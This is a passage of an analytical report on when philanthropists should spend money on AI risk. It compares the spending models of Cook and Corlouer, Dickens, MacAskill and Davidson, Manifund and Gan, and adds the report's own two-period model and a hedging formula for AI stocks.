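No formula gives the best schedule, so Cook and Corlouer looked for it numerically. They gave each stock (money, research and influence) a shadow price v, the gain in U from having one more unit of it. On the best plan, the last dollar adds the same amount to U whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved. Each shadow price satisfies dv/dt = −∂H/∂(stock), where H, the Hamiltonian, adds the current contribution to U to the value of the changes in the three stocks. (The posted equations lack this minus sign.) The starting stocks are known, and at the end of the period, money and the shadow prices of research and influence must all be zero. A computer searches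 for a path that satisfies the conditions at both ends, but it may find a good schedule rather than the best one.

### What the model implied in 2022

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. The table gives the average yearly spending rate for 2022 to 2030, with the gain in U over a constant 4% a year in brackets:

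| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ("easy") | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% ("medium") | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% ("hard") | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

(The ranges are there because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for those cases in different places.)

In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder far below the steep part of the curve gains little from small increases in spending. With decades left, the funder can let the money grow until it can pay for a bigger push, but eight years is too short for that.

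The best schedule usually did 5% to 15% better than spending only the returns. But spending only the returns is already fast in this model, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. They chose the high starting rate because the wealth of effective altruist donors had been growing by about 21% a year as new donors joined. A fund that spent 12% of its money each year would still grow for about six years.

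That growth figure depended heavily on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, which made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in October 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of about 7% a year, close to the 5% case that Cook and Corlouer had labelled "highly pessimistic". They reported that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but that it remains above the actual rate.

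The loss also matters because it reduces the starting sum, which they had set at $4 billion. Starting with a tenth of that cut U from 0.32 to 0.09, and starting with ten times as much raised it to 0.67. The richer funder should also spend a larger share each year, since it can aim for the steep part of the curve right away, while the poorer one has to save up to reach it. Merton's donor, by contrast, spends the same fraction at every level of wealth.

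The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook described spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In late November 2022, Cook therefore drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges and looked for simple spending rules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These runs used few samples, but they are a better guide to what the model supported than the 35% figure, which depended on both an early AGI and a hard problem. Even the 2030 column is slow by today's inputs, since its median AGI date was eight years away.

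Trammell commented that the model's approach was largely right for someone who can allocate the whole AI safety budget. A donor with only part of the budget faces a game against other funders, which is much harder to solve. Trammell also found errors that made the numbers unreliable, including one that made the value of fire-alarm spending depend on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results did not include a fire alarm and that, because funders share a goal, treating them as a single funder was a tolerable approximation. Even after this reply, there is little reason to trust the model's estimate that a fire alarm would raise U by 36% to 56%.

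Another reader doubted that funders could spend so much more without doing harm, for example by gaining a reputation for waste. The model assumes there are always more projects to fund, each slightly worse than the last, but funders in 2022 may already have been paying for everything they thought worthwhile. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety research that other people would pay for, an omission that matters most if AGI is far away.

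### Heavy spending after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer also built a simpler model, in which the funder has a stock of capacity that includes skills, people and trust as well as money. The funder can "crunch", which means using up capacity on direct work that quickly loses its value. The work keeps about 61% of its value after one year and 37% after two. If the median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI is 2030, the funder should crunch 5% to 10% of capacity a year. If the median is later, the funder should crunch no more than about 3% a year.

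In every case the heaviest crunching came after the single most likely year for AGI. One commenter found this counterintuitive enough that it might be a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer attributed the result to capacity growing faster than the discounted probability of AGI falls, so a delay still gains more than it loses.

The result is less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year in a log-normal forecast comes long before the median. In the forecast with a median of 2040, the most likely year is about 2027, and most of the probability falls after that year. The weak point is the assumption that capacity would grow by 40% a year at first and 20% later. At ordinary investment returns, the argument for delay would be much weaker.

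### Why another model recommends only 5%

Michael Dickens also modelled AI timelines and got much lower spending rates. In his model, a donor decides once a decade, over two centuries, how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if too little research has been done by then; otherwise, the donor's utility is the logarithm of the money left.

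With a median timeline of ten years, Dickens's donor spends about 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a century away, the donor spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Shorter timelines mean faster spending here too, but the rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's 25% to 35%.

Much of the gap arises because Dickens's donor values money left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave this money no value, and the donor spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, sometimes all of it at once. The two models also differ in their growth rates and in how they turn money into research, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect, but the difference is in the same direction as in the table of q values.

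### Lasting knowledge and temporary protection

The best time to give depends on whether a grant funds a lasting discovery or a year of protection. Dickens compared the two in a simple model of extinction risk from all causes, in which a donor gives either now or in a century. If spending lowers the risk permanently, giving later is better whenever the return on investment exceeds the yearly chance of extinction, which Dickens put at about 0.2%.

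Other people's future spending can reverse this. Suppose $10 million is enough to halve the risk and others will spend $100 billion on it in a century. In that case, giving now is better at any return below 3.2%, because the later work will happen anyway and early protection makes humanity more likely to survive to benefit from it.

If protection is temporary, each period needs its own spending, so a donor should generally spread spending out. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, a summary of a master's thesis, covers the extreme case in which spending lowers the risk only at the moment the money is spent. A small fund should then spend nothing until it has grown past a threshold, after which its yearly spending rises roughly linearly. Below the threshold, a dollar buys more safety if the donor invests it and spends it later, and the fund is too small to run into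 diminishing returns. The author warns that assuming such brief protection probably biases the result towards giving too late.

AGI concentrates the danger around one uncertain date, so the value of earlier spending depends on how much of what it buys is still useful then. At Cook and Corlouer's rates, 74% of the research bought ten years before AGI is still useful when it arrives, but only 8% of the influence. A donor who expects AGI in ten years can therefore buy research now, but would do better to buy influence later if its price stayed the same. Cook and Corlouer expected that price to rise steeply, however. They found that fast early spending could be best even with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, if influence soon becomes expensive and research is a poor substitute for it.

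### Which timelines to plan for

A donor unsure when AGI will arrive also has to consider in which scenarios money would do the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, proposes weighting each scenario by its probability multiplied by its "leverage", the expected impact if that scenario occurs. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and a dollar does twice as much good in that case as it would otherwise, the early scenario gets a third of the weight.

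A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave several reasons to expect higher leverage if AGI is near: fewer people are working on the problem now, plans have less time to go out of date, and an early AGI is more dangerous, which gives most safety work more to achieve. The last reason is the least secure, because a world can be so dangerous that a donor's money barely changes the odds. In Cook and Corlouer's results for a median of 2030, the best schedule gained 38% over constant 4% spending when the problem was easy and only 12% when it was hard.

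## The case for holding money until AI can do the work, and the replies

Fast spending suits a donor whose money will be useless once AGI arrives. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, think money may do far more good then than it does now. In a July 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discussed early-stage research on the question and argued that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

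### The proposal

Part of the argument is about returns. MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. For tenfold growth between mid-2026 and the end of 2029, the money would have to nearly double every year.

They also expect the money to buy more later. Charities struggle to grow because they have to recruit and train people. If AI systems can fully replace human workers, a donor could pay for a large research staff almost at once and direct it to neglected subjects. Their examples include biodefence, information security, interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and population ethics. Large institutions would be slow to adapt to cheap intellectual work, so faster donors might find what the episode's summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains".

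All this requires money to stay useful after AGI arrives, which means a low q in the previous section's terms. MacAskill and Davidson say donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and ways to spend money even after superintelligence.

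MacAskill and Davidson raised several doubts about waiting themselves. New money may crowd out the donor's own. A richer world may offer worse opportunities, and heavy spending can attract grifters or distort a field. The donor's values may also drift during the wait, and one remedy MacAskill and Davidson discussed was to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill's main worry was that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which AI labour cannot speed up.

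They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a small donor can find good uses for all their money today without running into the hiring bottleneck.

### The replies

The most detailed response is *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which a staff member at Manifund, a grantmaking charity, posted in August 2026 after seeing a draft from Forethought. In the draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposed 30% to 50%. Forethought does not appear to have published the draft by early December 2026, so the 5% figure is second-hand and may have changed.

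If "budget" means the whole sum set aside for giving, MacAskill's figure of 5% by the end of 2029 means spending about 1.5% a year before investment growth, and Manifund's range means spending about 10% to 18% a year. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion soon, but his rate is close to what a very patient donor would spend under Merton's rule.

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him as saying that there are good opportunities now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money today is often to prepare to give more, and faster, when the crucial time comes.

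Manifund answered that donors could easily find more to fund. It pointed to the $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 American elections, and argued that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. (American foundations and donor-advised funds can't legally pay for election campaigns, so this option is open only to donors who still hold the money personally.)

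Manifund's other worry was that if a donor waits until AI is much better before giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, people may already have lost their influence. MacAskill himself made a related point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argued that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

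Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. His objection seems to have been about catastrophe, since another participant conceded that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. That participant suggested this was because MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, and so puts more weight on steering towards the best of them than on survival itself.

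### A two-period model

The following model is original to this report. It shows what a donor must believe to choose 5%, 30% or 50%.

Suppose the donor spends a share s of the fund now and invests the rest, which grows by a factor G before the donor spends it during the intelligence explosion. Let ω be the weight of the later period, meaning how many times as much good the same spending does then, multiplied by the chance that money is still useful. The donor maximises

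u(s) + ω·u((1 − s)G)

where u is the same function as in Merton's problem. On the best plan, the last dollar spent now does as much good as the last dollar saved, so s^(−η) = ωG·((1 − s)G)^(−η). This gives

ω = ((1 − s)/s)^η × G^(η − 1)

The table shows the weight that would justify each plan if money grows tenfold:

| Curvature η | 5% now | 30% now | 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
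| 1 | 19 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 3,600 | 54 | 10 |

At η = 1, the rate of return does not affect how much a donor should spend now. Spending 5% now is optimal only if the donor gives the later period 19 times the weight of the present. If there is an even chance that money will be useless by then, the same spending must do 38 times as much good later if money is still useful. Manifund's range corresponds to a weight between 1 and 2.3.

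High returns alone don't justify waiting. If money grows a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the weight needed for the 5% plan falls to 0.4 at η = 0.5 but rises to about 36,000 at η = 2, where Merton's income effect dominates.

The claim about hiring therefore matters more than the forecast of returns. If AI workers let a donor spend ten times as much with little loss of quality, η will be low during the intelligence explosion and the 5% plan is easy to defend. If hiring is a bottleneck now but not later, the case for waiting is even stronger than the table shows, because the table uses one η for both periods. But if projects still depend on trust, permission or slow experiments, η stays high and justifying the 5% plan requires an implausible weight.

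### Will other donors' money grow as fast?

Manifund's main objection is that the model leaves out other donors. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from people who hold AI stocks will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor will supply only about 1% of that year's funding. Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to the donor's share of funding, so the later year would have to matter about 50 times as much to make waiting worthwhile.

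The $100 billion figure may be too high. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. With that figure in Manifund's example, the later year must matter 19 times as much. What the new donors choose to fund matters as much as how rich they become, because that multiple falls to 2.4 if only a tenth of the $37 billion goes to the causes the donor cares about.

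Much of the money now has a market price. Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed its shares in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The company's Public Benefit Fund held about $74 billion of this, and the rest was stock that employees had pledged and the company's matching contributions. The total excludes the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing describes that pledge as "voluntary, revocable".

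The value of these commitments rises and falls with AI stocks. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same founders' pledge at the last private share price. The pledge's value rose about 40% in under a month, though no one had pledged more. The Public Benefit Fund could grow even faster than the shares, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50%. If the share price rose by half and the board made the first addition, the fund would be worth about 2.1 times as much. OpenAI also plans a listing, and Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

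Manifund's objection looks right about growth, because a donor who buys AI stocks today can't expect their wealth to grow faster than that of people who already own them. It is less clear that the new money will compete with a donor who cares about AI risk. Canelakes lists Anthropic's recent commitments, which include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits. Another $40 million went to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Many employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare.

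The new donors also can't spend yet. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders up to a year. MacAskill expects the money to arrive "in a staggered way over the next year", according to a newspaper interview quoted in nescio13's *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026). A donor with cash today therefore has an advantage, but it may last only until late 2027, after which other donors could pay for early work themselves.

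Other funders may choose to wait, since some of them may accept MacAskill's argument. If most of them wait for the intelligence explosion, they will all have money to spend at the same time, which lowers the value of each saved dollar and raises the value of spending earlier. This is Trammell's game between funders, except that everyone is trying to be the patient one.

### Can organisations absorb the money later?

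Manifund argues that organisations need years to work out what to do, build trust inside the team and earn legitimacy outside it. Donors also need to practise by making grants and learning from them. MacAskill also favours spending that prepares for later giving, but he treats it as separate from ordinary grants. Manifund thinks the two are nearly the same, because an ordinary grant also creates an organisation that can use more money later.

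*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant. Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would pay for about a thousand grants of that size. Human staff alone could not quickly find a thousand teams like Redwood.

A much smaller charity also shows how slow growth can be. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a letter from Balsa Research, a policy charity Mowshowitz works with. One person mostly ran Balsa for its first three years. In late 2025 it raised enough to expand, and in May 2026 it hired a full-time analyst. It now wants $650,000, which it says would let it grow about as fast as is realistic over the next year. Balsa is only one small group and works mainly on subjects other than AI risk, but a hundred times the money would not have produced a hundred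 times the work by now.

AI workers could remove the delay in hiring. They would help less with building a government's trust in an adviser, or with projects that take a fixed amount of time, such as testing how crops grow in nuclear winter conditions. A donor who plans to wait could pay for those projects now and leave desk research for later. Manifund doubts that donors can move well from giving small sums to giving very large ones. It cites MacKenzie Scott, who gave away billions within a few years, as the classic case, but gives no evidence that her grants went badly.

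### Is safety research worth more early or late?

The most direct question for a donor who wants to make AI safe is when a dollar of research reduces the danger most. Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, model the same timing trade-off for an AI company's computing power rather than for donations.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard rate of catastrophe by e^(−S). Knowledge gained earlier therefore reduces the risk for more of the 18 months.

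For this reason, the best plan in Gan's main scenario calls for more safety research early on, relative to the computing power that customers get. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, early safety research that reduces customers' services by 11.5% over the period lowers it to 51%. If it starts at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. Both starting probabilities are assumptions, and the higher one comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

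But some waiting can still be worthwhile on Gan's numbers. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, so research finished at the halfway point can still reduce most of it. Ignoring diminishing returns, a donor gains by holding money until then if it will buy at least a third more research, as a fund that doubles would. The argument fails for longer waits because the danger left to reduce falls to zero by the end of the period.

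Diminishing returns make a late burst of spending less attractive. In Gan's scenario, half of the usual safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of what the company spends. Ten times the safety computing power therefore only about doubles the speed of learning. A donor who waits for a tenfold return would get only that doubling and would have much less time to use the money.

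Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety research, not on the amount. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so the same share takes eight times as much computing power after 18 months, which favors doing research early. MacAskill and Davidson instead expect a dollar to buy far more research later, because AI will do the work. Gan notes that the case for early research can fail if safety research becomes more productive fast enough.

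*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the same tension when a regulator caps monthly risk. Later research may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date, but waiting leaves people unprotected from earlier dangers. In the paper's scenario, the final model's hazard without safety research is about 57 times the cap. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, it needs at least 17 months to bring the hazard down to the cap. These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

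The models give some support for holding AI risk money until AI can do useful safety research, but very little for waiting until the intelligence explosion is well under way. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, AI already does a good deal of research work, so the better time to buy that work may be close.

### AI stocks as a hedge

MacAskill's plan also affects how a donor invests. Merton gets a constant stock share by assuming that the value of a given sum doesn't depend on how the stock market has done. That assumption probably fails for a donor concerned with AI, because the progress that lifts AI stocks also changes what needs funding.

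Let e be the percentage by which the donor's last dollar becomes more useful when AI stocks rise by 1%, with the size of the fund held fixed. Adding this link to Merton's problem changes the best share in AI stocks to

π = (μ − r)/(ησ²) + e/η

The new term can be positive or negative. If fast progress makes safety work more urgent, e is positive, and the donor wants extra AI stocks to have more money when it matters most. At η = 2, e = 0.5 adds 25 percentage points to the share. If fast progress makes money useless sooner, e is negative, and the donor should hold less than Merton's formula gives. The share is also no longer constant, because e can change as AGI approaches.

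Other donors' portfolios lower e. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that AI company employees and established funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. He asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher.

Suppose other funders hold $9 billion in AI stocks and one donor keeps $1 billion in safe assets. An 80% crash in AI stocks would cut the field's total from $10 billion to $2.8 billion. At η = 1, an extra dollar would then do about 3.6 times as much good as before, if the need for safety work stayed the same. But another of Chen's commenters thought that money might matter much less after such a crash, since it would probably mean that dangerous AI is further away. If the crash cut the value of safety work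 by more than about 72%, an extra dollar would do less good than before, and the donor would have no reason to insure against the crash.

Whether such high returns are possible is also disputed. One reader of Manifund's reply remarked that if outsized returns were so easy to get, everyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so a hundredfold gain would make it worth about $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. An intelligence explosion might create that much wealth, but a donor would still have to own shares in the companies that capture it.
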